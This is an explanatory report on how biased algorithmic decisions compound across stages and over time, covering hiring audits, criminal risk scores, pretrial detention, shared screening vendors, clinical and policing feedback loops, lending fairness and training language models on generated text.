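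The correlation of 0.9 is an illustration, and the correlation in some human panels is probably much lower. Arbuzov cites a study of performance ratings in which individual raters' quirks explained 62% of the variation in one sample of managers and 53% in another, while effects shared by raters of the same kind, such as bosses or peers, were small. However, comparing raters can't reveal a bias they all share, because it cancels out of every comparison. Panels of language models may be closer to 0.9, since researchers have found that different models' errors are correlated.

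### A seven-stage employment service

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the job-matching service of Barcelona's city council. An employer sends a vacancy to the agency, Barcelona Activa, which assigns it to an analyst. The analyst chooses search terms, runs them through a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns, and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit divides this process into seven stages and covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

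The service looked fair to women overall, but results were less even within the pipeline. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's.

| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | about the same | about the same | 1.01 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
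| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted, so a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to reach the shortlist. But these gaps did not add up to a large overall gender gap in hiring. Differences between age groups were also smaller at hiring than at shortlisting. The hiring figures should be treated with some caution because the agency does not systematically record what happens after it hands over a shortlist.

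The results by country of origin look more like a bias that multiplies across stages. Candidates from other EU countries were shortlisted at 0.57 times the rate of Spanish candidates and forwarded to employers at 0.39 times the rate. If everyone forwarded had first been shortlisted, then shortlisted candidates from other EU countries were forwarded at about 0.68 times the rate of shortlisted Spanish candidates. Differences in language skills or qualifications could explain part of the gap at both steps, but the audit had no data on them. Its figures for candidates from outside the EU are unusable because it reports that 0.077% of a group of 242 were forwarded, which is less than one person.

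People aged 55 and over were missing altogether, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. If one stage passes nobody from a group, later stages cannot select anyone from it. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age, but the gap could also come from who registers or how someone prepared the dataset.

The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if women's chances relative to men's had not changed. The rest of the narrowing came from a rise in the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9. Galdón-Clavell could not establish why the ratio rose. Barcelona Activa kept no record of the search terms its analysts chose or the profiles the platform left out, so nobody can calculate the ratios for those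 stages.

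## How can one wrong decision follow a person into later ones?

The stages of a hiring process all belong to one application, but a wrong decision can also harm a person years later, when judges or employers who had no part in it make their own decisions. They may consult a record that contains the wrong decision, or they may use the same software, which makes the same mistake again.

### A record that feeds the next score

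Risk scores in criminal courts depend heavily on a defendant's past. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds points for earlier convictions. If a high score contributes to a conviction, that conviction raises the person's next score.

*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) models this process with Pólya's urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn starts with one blue ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw stands for one risk assessment, and blue means "high risk". The person's score is the share of blue balls in the urn, which is also their chance of a high-risk result next time.

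Everyone starts with a score of 1/2. A high-risk result at the first assessment leaves two blue balls out of three, so the score rises to 2/3. A low-risk result lowers it to 1/3. Two identical people can therefore get scores of 2/3 and 1/3 purely by chance. After a second assessment, the possible scores are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, each with a probability of one third. In the long run, people's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

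Each person's score eventually settles, and the early assessments affect it most. The first moves the score by 17 percentage points, while the tenth moves a score near 50% by about 4.

The spread also depends on how strongly each decision affects the next. Laufer varies this by changing the number of balls added after each draw, including fractions of a ball.

| Balls added per draw | Score after one high-risk result | Score after one low-risk result | Typical long-run distance from 0.5 (standard deviation) |
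|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

With ten balls, most people end up close to 0 or 1, although they all started the same. Laufer stresses that these results are theoretical. The urn also doesn't account for the order of events, whereas the Public Safety Assessment specifically includes missed court dates in the past two years.

### Does a small bias amplify?

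Laufer's abstract makes a stronger claim, that "even a very small or undetectable level of bias" can amplify until groups visibly differ. The plain urn does not behave this way. If it holds *n* balls, of which a share *p* are blue, then adding *k* balls changes the share to

(*np* + *kX*) / (*n* + *k*),

where *X* is 1 after a blue draw and 0 after a red one. Since *X* is 1 with probability *p*, its average is *p*, and the average new share is (*np* + *kp*)/(*n* + *k*) = *p*. The expected score never changes. If one group starts at an average of 0.55 and another at 0.50, the expected gap is still 5 points after a hundred assessments. Individuals within each group drift far apart, but the gap between the groups neither grows nor closes.

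The paper doesn't analyse groups, but a longer draft, *Beyond Validity* (Laufer, 2021), does. It reaches the same result and concludes that unequal starting scores are unlikely to make the groups diverge. The draft then changes the model so that every assessment adds a small push, with a weight of 0.01, towards "high risk" for Black defendants and towards "low risk" for white defendants. If both groups start at 0.5, the expected gap after *m* assessments is

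1 − 0.99^*m*,

or 1 point after one assessment, about 10 after ten and about 40 after fifty. The gap grows because new bias enters each time, as it does when every stage of a hiring process favours the same group. Over the first ten assessments, the growth is little more than simple addition.

A cut-off can turn a small initial difference into a large one without any new bias. In the plain urn, someone with a score of 0.55 has a 55% chance of a high-risk result. Suppose a court instead treats everyone above 0.5 as high risk and everyone below as low risk, with each result adding one ball to the original two. The same person is then certain to get a high-risk result.

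| | Score at the start | After one assessment | After ten assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person just above the cut-off | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Person just below it | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Difference | 10 points | 40 points | 85 points |

Real systems use thresholds, as Laufer notes, so an error near the cut-off could have lasting consequences. But the calculation assumes that only past results affect the score. If people's later conduct also counts, or the tool ignores old convictions, the effect of an early error can fade.

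Standard tests of risk tools would probably miss such effects. Researchers usually check whether released defendants with higher scores were arrested more often over the next year or two. If harsh treatment makes someone more likely to be arrested, perhaps because they lose a job, their high score may look accurate in the next test. The test would not show that an earlier score had helped make the later one accurate.

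### What detention does to a record

The urn model assumes that one decision changes the evidence for the next. Some of the best evidence that this happens in courts comes from pretrial detention, in which a court holds someone who is awaiting trial. Judges tend to detain people with more serious cases, so a simple comparison of detained and released defendants would be misleading.

*The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) avoided this problem by using the random assignment of judges. Some judges detain more people than others, so defendants with similar cases face different chances of detention purely by luck. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) found that in shoplifting cases, the strictest magistrate was 30 percentage points more likely to detain a defendant than the most lenient one.

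Dobbie and colleagues studied more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, according to the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018). They found that detention before trial made conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. According to estimates from the 2016 working paper, quoted in International Business Times, release before trial lowered the chance of a guilty finding by 15.6 percentage points, from an average of about 57% among detained defendants. Stevenson estimated a smaller effect, with detention raising the chance of conviction by 6.6 points, compared with an average conviction rate of 50%.

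Dobbie and colleagues found that detention had no net effect on future crime but reduced people's chances of having a formal job. Their 2016 working paper also reports that detained defendants committed fewer crimes and missed fewer court dates before trial, which benefits the public. These results suggest that detention can make people look riskier to the next tool without making them more dangerous. However, Laufer's draft cites research by Gupta and colleagues that found more reoffending after detention in Philadelphia.

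A wrongful conviction can count against a person in later decisions, as Terrence Wilkerson's case shows. In *Compounding Injustice*, O'Brien (2021) recounts that police arrested Wilkerson in 2000, at 19, for a robbery he did not commit. The court judged him likely to miss his court date and set a large bail that he couldn't pay. After ten months in the Rikers Island jail, he accepted a plea deal that sent him to prison for two years. Seventeen years later, police arrested him for another robbery he had not committed, and this time an algorithm counted the old conviction against him. The court set bail at $25,000, but a judge cut it to $2,500 after seeing how weak the evidence was. Wilkerson was then able to go home and work on his defence, and he was acquitted.

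O'Brien compares such cascades to the butterfly effect and writes that small errors in early assessments "invariably" compound, but acknowledges a lack of empirical research on cascades in criminal justice. The available estimates suggest that much of an error's effect can fade from one decision to the next. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the false positive rate was 21.4 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Suppose a court detained everyone with a higher-risk label and released everyone else. If detention raised the conviction rate by 15.6 points, this gap would add about 3.3 points to the difference in convictions between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend. With Stevenson's estimate of detention's effect, it would add 1.4 points. In either case, some people would gain a criminal record because of a biased score, but the added difference in convictions would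 be much smaller than the original gap.

Laufer's draft also estimates how sentences affect later sentences, using Philadelphia court records from 2011. In a sample of 6,215 cases, and after accounting for criminal history and the seriousness of the charges, each extra day of a sentence went with 0.129 extra days of later sentences. The count ran until two years after the earliest release date. If each of those later days had the same effect in turn, one extra day would lead to a total of

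1 + 0.129 + 0.129² + … ≈ 1.15 days.

So the effect would fade quickly instead of growing. Laufer warns that judges may have known things that aren't in the records, in which case part of the association isn't causal. A two-year window could also miss effects that last as long as they did for Wilkerson.

### One vendor, many employers

Software can repeat a mistake even when nobody records the first one. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them.

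| | Five unrelated systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People whom all five employers reject | 0.3 on average | 200 |
| People whom no employer rejects | about 328 | 800 |

The shared system makes no more mistakes than the separate ones, but it concentrates them on the same 200 people. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms, and "systemic rejection" for a person being turned down by every employer they apply to.

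In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied both with data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other firms. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Unlike most earlier researchers, they could follow the same person's applications to different companies.

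Applicants screened by pymetrics played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Pymetrics kept a person's game results for 330 days and reused them for other positions, so one bad performance could count against someone at several companies. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so anyone who applied to two employers with the same model received the same score from both.

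### Racial gaps that disappear in the total

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, the software passed the four-fifths rule for every racial group. They then tested each position separately and counted a failure as an adverse impact only if the difference was also statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
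|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate of 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with an adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group for each position, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

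Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the research, explains the pooling problem with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the finance job. Each group receives 110 recommendations in total, but the finance job recommends Black applicants at only 0.67 times the white rate. In the real data, only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so the total probably looks acceptable more because many positions with small gaps dilute the large ones than because opposite biases cancel out.

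Bommasani and colleagues note that official guidance on New York City's Local Law 144 appears to let auditors pool data from several employers, which could hide a serious disparity at one of them.

The results also show the limits of a common mitigation method. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Outside researchers, whom it funded, inspected seven models and confirmed that it had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Some of its models still failed the four-fifths rule with real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why, but a model can pass the rule on its test data and fail it when a different mix of people applies.

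These figures are incomplete because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers analysed only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported it. They expect their totals to be too low, because they couldn't count affected people who left the question blank. The rates could be too high or too low if people who answered the question differ from those who didn't.

### How often does every employer say no?

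Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations from the software, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, those figures would be about 3% (0.418⁴) and 0.02% (0.418¹⁰). Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was significantly higher than that baseline at every number of applications they tested. The 4% figure is much less certain than the 10% figure because it represents only about 20 of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications, whereas 35,712 people made four.

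A rate above this baseline doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections, because unrelated employers may also reject the same people if some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any employer and the other half have a 63.6% chance, which averages 41.8%. Even if the employers decide independently, 8.3% of applicants will be rejected by all four, close to the observed 10%. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection.

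Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictional job applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani and colleagues used the results as a comparison to support their finding, calculating how often an applicant got no callback from any company.

| Number of applications | No callbacks expected if decisions were independent | No callbacks observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
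| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates were close to what independent decisions would produce, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants' résumés to be equally appealing, so the results could look independent even if the companies all wanted the same things. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants. The reused game results and shared models are more direct evidence that the vendor linked some decisions.

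Bommasani and colleagues also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics run the game results of a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and obtained results for 939 people. Even the least successful person received recommendations from 52 of the models (11%).

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they drew positions at random from those that shared applicants with the jobs that person had applied for. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only put an application in front of a human recruiter, so getting an interview could take many more applications. In the real data, 84% of people applied for just one pymetrics-screened position.

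The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters could hardly have read them all. But employers used the scores in different ways, and the data don't show whom they interviewed or hired. The games also differ from the résumé-reading language models that employers can now use, so the rates may not apply to today's systems.

### When does an arbitrary rejection become unjust?

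The philosophers Kathleen Creel, one of Bommasani's coauthors, and Deborah Hellman have asked whether such rejections wrong anyone. They begin with a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is foolish, but they argue that it doesn't wrong the people it excludes. An employer may not discriminate by race or break promises to applicants, but it has no general duty to them to pursue its own interests efficiently.

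Algorithms can learn arbitrary rules. One system for diagnosing pneumonia appeared to work because it recognised the word "PORTABLE" on scans from a mobile machine, which staff used more often for patients who had the disease. A hiring model could learn to reject graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to be poor employees.

Creel and Hellman argue that a hiring rule is morally different when many employers use it. Someone rejected by one manager for a silly reason can apply elsewhere, but a shared rule may shut them out of much of the job market. Exclusion on that scale does serious harm and needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even an accurate rule may not be sufficiently justified if it benefits only employers, while the people it excludes lose most of their opportunities.

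This argument covers people whom the usual fairness measures miss. A system can have equal error rates for men and women, and for every racial group, and still reject the same few individuals wherever it is used. Breaking up a dominant vendor would not necessarily help, because competitors that train on similar data may learn the same arbitrary patterns. Creel and Hellman therefore favour making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness to selection.

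How far the argument applies depends on how much of the market a system controls. In the simulation, Pymetrics did not shut anyone out completely, but needing 25 applications instead of 10 is a burden for someone who can't afford a long search. A longer search may also leave a gap in the person's work history. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment reduces the chance of an interview, so a mistaken rejection could hurt someone's chances even at an employer that has never used the software.

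## How do biased decisions distort the data a system learns from?

A mistaken rejection can also affect other people, because developers regularly retrain their systems on new records that the systems' own decisions helped to produce. If a hospital, police force or bank acts on a biased prediction, the result may later look like evidence that the prediction was right.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

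*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so it collects less speech like theirs |
| Individual | The person | A news feed shifts a reader's opinions towards the articles it recommends |
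| Feature | The recorded facts about a person | A borrower's credit score rises after they repay a loan |
| Outcome | The result the system tries to predict | A bank charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them |

The urn model of a criminal record, in which one high-risk result raises the next score, is a feature loop.

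A feedback loop can increase a bias or remove it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups, one less interested in the content than the other. When users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger, the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In another run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bias eventually disappeared because each round gave the system accurate new information about its users. Loops do more damage when decisions corrupt the new data or determine which data the system receives.

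### When wrong predictions become labels

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) study how a model's errors can corrupt the labels it later learns from. Suppose a model in an intensive care unit wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital records a death, so the prediction looks correct. At the next update, the model learns from this record and becomes more confident that similar patients will die. Adam and colleagues call this error amplification. Over many updates, the model learns to predict its own earlier outputs instead of patients' actual prospects.

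Ordinary accuracy checks can miss the problem completely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die whatever the doctors did, and the model flags 70 of them. It also flags 19% of the other 900, and every false alarm leads to a death.

| | Judged by what would have happened without the model | Judged by the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 70 | 241 |
| False alarms | 171 | 0 |
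| Missed deaths | 30 | 30 |
| Survivors correctly predicted | 729 | 729 |
| Accuracy | 79.9% | 97.0% |

According to the records, the model never raises a false alarm. Hospitals often test a model in a "silent trial", in which doctors don't see its predictions, but these trials can't reveal the feedback loop because hidden predictions don't change anyone's treatment.

Adam and colleagues simulated the process with about 31,000 intensive care records from Boston. They trained models on data from 1996–1998 to predict death within 48 hours, then retrained them every year and tested each version on the following year's patients. The researchers only altered labels in old records, so no patient was at risk. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death.

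The damage depended heavily on the threshold for a warning. Developers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues instead set a minimum acceptable F1 score and chose the threshold with the fewest false alarms that met it, which gave a rate of 0.09. The usual threshold performed better at first, but after 2002 the models with fewer false alarms were better on average at ranking patients by risk. In the more complex of the two networks tested, the lower false positive rate eventually produced a better F1 score too.

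Complex models also deteriorated faster when false alarms were common, because they could fit the false labels more closely. Chen and colleagues showed that a more flexible model can close a gap caused by an overly simple rule. Such a model may still be a poor choice if its own errors will enter the training data.

Cleaning the data afterwards is hard. Adam and colleagues tried three methods for finding mislabelled cases. All three found randomly mislabelled cases in an income dataset better than chance, but they had more trouble with labels that the model had corrupted. In a credit dataset, none found the model-corrupted labels better than chance, probably because these labels agree with the model's existing pattern, whereas random mistakes contradict it.

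In a real hospital, doctors would overrule some false alarms, and this helps more than lowering the model's false positive rate by the same proportion. A model with a false positive rate of 0.2 deteriorated less when only half of its errors took effect than a model with a rate of 0.1 when all of its errors took effect.

The simulation didn't compare groups, but the same process could create a disparity between them. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups would die anyway, and the model's false positive rate is 20% for one group and 10% for the other. If every false positive leads to a death, the recorded death rates will be 28% and 19%. The next model will learn a nine-point difference in risk that the first model created. An auditor would see unequal base rates and might conclude that unequal error rates were mathematically unavoidable.

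Correct predictions can also distort the data a model learns from. If a warning prompts treatment that saves the patient, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record, and a model retrained on that record may underestimate the risk to similar patients. Adam and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs different methods.

Evidence from deployed systems is scarcer. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Nikhil Malik of the Zestimate, the home valuation published by the property website Zillow. Malik found that the Zestimate amplified pricing errors, particularly when an overestimate pushed up prices. His analysis was retrospective rather than experimental.

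### Crime that police find because they look

Police find some crimes on patrol, and residents report others. Only the crimes found on patrol depend directly on where officers go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when software sends officers wherever past records show the most crime, and then learns from what they find.

In the simplest model by Ensign and colleagues, one officer covers two districts. Each day the officer visits one, with a probability equal to its share of the recorded incidents. The officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to district A and an 11% chance in district B. If patrols matched the crime rates, B would get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%, but Ensign and colleagues proved that B gets all of them in the long run.

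If *b* is the share of visits that go to B, then B's expected share of new discoveries is

11*b* / [11*b* + 10(1 − *b*)].

Equal patrols give B 52.4% of the discoveries, which matches its share of the crime. But if the software then sends 52.4% of patrols to B, B produces 54.8% of the next discoveries. Each round counts the difference in crime again, because B has both slightly more crime and more officers looking for it. If the software uses only the latest month's discoveries, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by 10% a month.

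| Months | Share of patrols in B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 25 | 92% |
| 50 | 99% |

The basic model never discards old records, so it changes far more slowly. If the districts start with the same number of records, A's records have to grow roughly a thousandfold before B has twice as many as A. The proof shows where the process ends, but a real police force might never get close to it.

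If both districts have the same crime rate, the model doesn't learn that they are equal. A district that starts with 60 of 100 recorded incidents keeps getting 60% of patrols on average. Past biased policing therefore continues to influence patrols, but the expected imbalance doesn't grow. When discovery rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets almost all the patrols, regardless of the old records. That could be the district where crime is easiest to see, for example because people use drugs on the street rather than at home.

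Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using data from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents and used public health data to estimate actual drug use. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the model learned only from discovered crimes and gave older ones less and less weight, the area's share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

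Reports from residents greatly weaken the effect. If reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, the paper's formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier area in the long run, which is close to the correct figure. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, and its predictions stayed unreliable even when the data included many reported crimes.

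One correction is to discard some of the crimes police discover before they reach the prediction software. If district A gets 90% of patrols and district B gets 10%, the police drop 90% of their discoveries in A and 10% in B. With equal crime rates, each district then contributes 9% of what full coverage would find (0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B). In simulation, the corrected models moved towards the true crime rates, with PredPol's predictions fluctuating around them. A police force could do this without changing the software. But the correction adjusts only for how often officers visit, so it would not help if they overlook offences in one district that they would record in another.

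*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation in which Sankin and colleagues found that PredPol, in actual use, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could biased starting data alone. Researchers would need to follow predictions and patrols over time to tell which was responsible.

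### Borrowers who never get the chance to repay

A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. This makes mistaken refusals much harder to correct than mistaken approvals.

Suppose 85% of applicants would repay, whether their credit history is long or short. A bank has lent to 1,000 people with long histories and 10 with short ones, and it keeps lending to each group as long as at least 80% have repaid. There is an 18% chance that three or more of the 10 defaulted by chance. If so, the bank stops lending to people with short histories and collects no more data on them, so its random error becomes a lasting bias against them. The chance of the same mistake about people with long histories is negligible because the bank has much more data on them. If the bank had instead been too optimistic about people with short histories, it would have kept lending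 to them and seen the defaults.

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, tested ways to reduce this problem. They used invented loan applications over ten quarters, because real data don't record whether refused applicants would have repaid. Three methods approved some borderline applicants to learn from them. One chose them at random, another favoured those most likely to repay, and the third picked people whose estimates were too uncertain to rule out approval. A fourth method trained the model to consider estimated gains and losses on loans it refused as well as actual results on loans it approved.

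When the simulated data contained moderate bias, the fourth method produced much smaller disparities between groups without reducing profit. The three exploratory methods gave results similar to one another and to ordinary lending. When the data contained no bias, the fourth method made slightly less profit.

It is unclear how far the fourth method's success would carry over to a real bank. For a refused applicant, its training formula relies on the model's own estimate of repayment and rewards the model for raising that estimate, with no repayment record to check it against. This could offset a bias against refused applicants, but it could also hide real risk. Lee and colleagues describe their methods as illustrations, not products ready for use. They also warn that approving people partly at random may conflict with non-discrimination law because it treats similar applicants differently.

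### When does a loop settle?

Some predictions change the outcome they are about. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020. Suppose a borrower has a 5% chance of default at the lowest interest rate, and the bank charges more as its predicted risk rises, which adds half of the predicted risk to the actual risk:

actual risk = 5% + ½ × predicted risk.

If the bank starts by predicting a 5% risk, the actual risk is 7.5%. When it retrains its model and predicts 7.5%, the risk rises to 8.75%. The figures approach 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome and further retraining changes nothing. Researchers call such a model performatively stable.

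If the bank had started by overestimating the risk at 20%, the predictions would have fallen to 15%, then 12.5%, and eventually to the same 10%. The loop removes the original error but creates a distortion, because half of the final risk comes from the higher interest. An auditor would still find the prediction accurate. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of actual risk, the predictions would keep rising.

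In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) found a condition that limits bias when a model's output is later used as training data. They consider an image-tagging program that learns from photographs online. Some people tag their photographs by hand, others let the program do it, and the next version learns from both.

Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A program that always picks the likelier tag will label every woman a nurse. This minimizes its mistakes but raises the share of "nurse" tags from 67% to 100%. A program that assigns tags at random in the original proportions will keep the share at 67%, so its output doesn't make the next dataset more biased.

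A training method is "consistently calibrated" if the model's output is about as biased as its training data. This differs from the calibration of risk scores. Let δ be the most bias that one round of training can add. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the model labels *k*. In the long run, the model's excess bias *e* over the original human labels comes partly from its own earlier output and partly from the latest training:

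*e* = [*k*/(*m* + *k*)] × *e* + δ, which gives *e* = δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the excess never goes above this level. If training adds at most 2 percentage points and people supply half of the new labels, the excess stays within 4 points however many rounds follow. If people supply only a fifth, the limit is 10 points. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit. The human labels may also be biased, and limiting the excess does not remove that bias.

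Taori and Hashimoto tested this by retraining real models. An image classifier was about as stable as they had predicted. A program that labels people's roles in photographs already added a lot of gender bias in one round, and the bias grew significantly with further rounds. Language models produced more toxic and repetitive text over time, but the increase was smaller when they sampled words at random according to their probabilities than when they searched for the most likely sequence. Taori and Hashimoto also report that Google researchers began watermarking machine translations so that they could avoid training on them.

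### When a fairness rule has delayed effects

Correcting a system once may not be enough if the feedback loop that produced the bias is still running. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that the loop can bring the disparity back, and they suggest that designers pursue fairness over a period instead of enforcing it at every step.

A correction can also harm the people it is meant to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. Suppose repaying a loan raises a score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank needs a higher chance, say 80%, because it loses far more on a default than it earns in interest on a repaid loan.

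In a hypothetical disadvantaged group, 30% of people have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 40% chance. A bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 30% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +11.5 |
| 70% | +3.5 |
| 90% | −4.5 |

Without a rule, the bank would approve 30% of the group. A rule that raises the rate to 50% helps the group, since the additional borrowers gain more on average than they lose. But suppose the rule requires equal approval rates, and the bank would otherwise approve 90% of a much larger, better-off group. To protect its profits from the larger group, the bank will set the common rate close to 90%, and the smaller group's average score will fall.

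Liu and colleagues show that requiring equal approval rates across groups, or equal opportunity for creditworthy applicants, can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule. When a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the bank than to raise the borrower's expected score, lending purely for profit never lowers a group's average score, but it may help the group much less than a well-chosen rule would.

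Biased measurement strengthens the case for a fairness rule. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends too little to that group, so it can raise the approval rate further before loans start to do harm. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank chooses the approval rate that most improves the group's scores within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers.

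Their experiments used real credit scores from 2003 but assumed how loans would change those scores instead of following actual borrowers. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect, on average, on a person's score. If being refused credit harms people, the case for lending more is stronger. Later researchers have tried to measure such effects. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey, describes methods that use later data to estimate the delayed impact of decisions and use that estimate to guide the next ones.

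### Training on AI-generated text

Training language models on text that earlier models wrote creates a feedback loop. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models over-represent common patterns in their training data, so the text they generate leaves out many unusual perspectives. A model trained on that text can end up with an exaggerated version of the original model's social biases.

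Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the openings of human biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after being shown three human examples.

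The gender gap in the table summarises how differently the model recognised men's and women's professions. A lower score means more equal recognition. Guessing scores about 25% on the general knowledge test.

| Training text | Gender gap | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Continued openings, round 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% |
| Continued openings, round 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
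| New biographies, round 1 | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| New biographies, round 2 | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| New biographies, round 5 | 13.5 | 24.6% |

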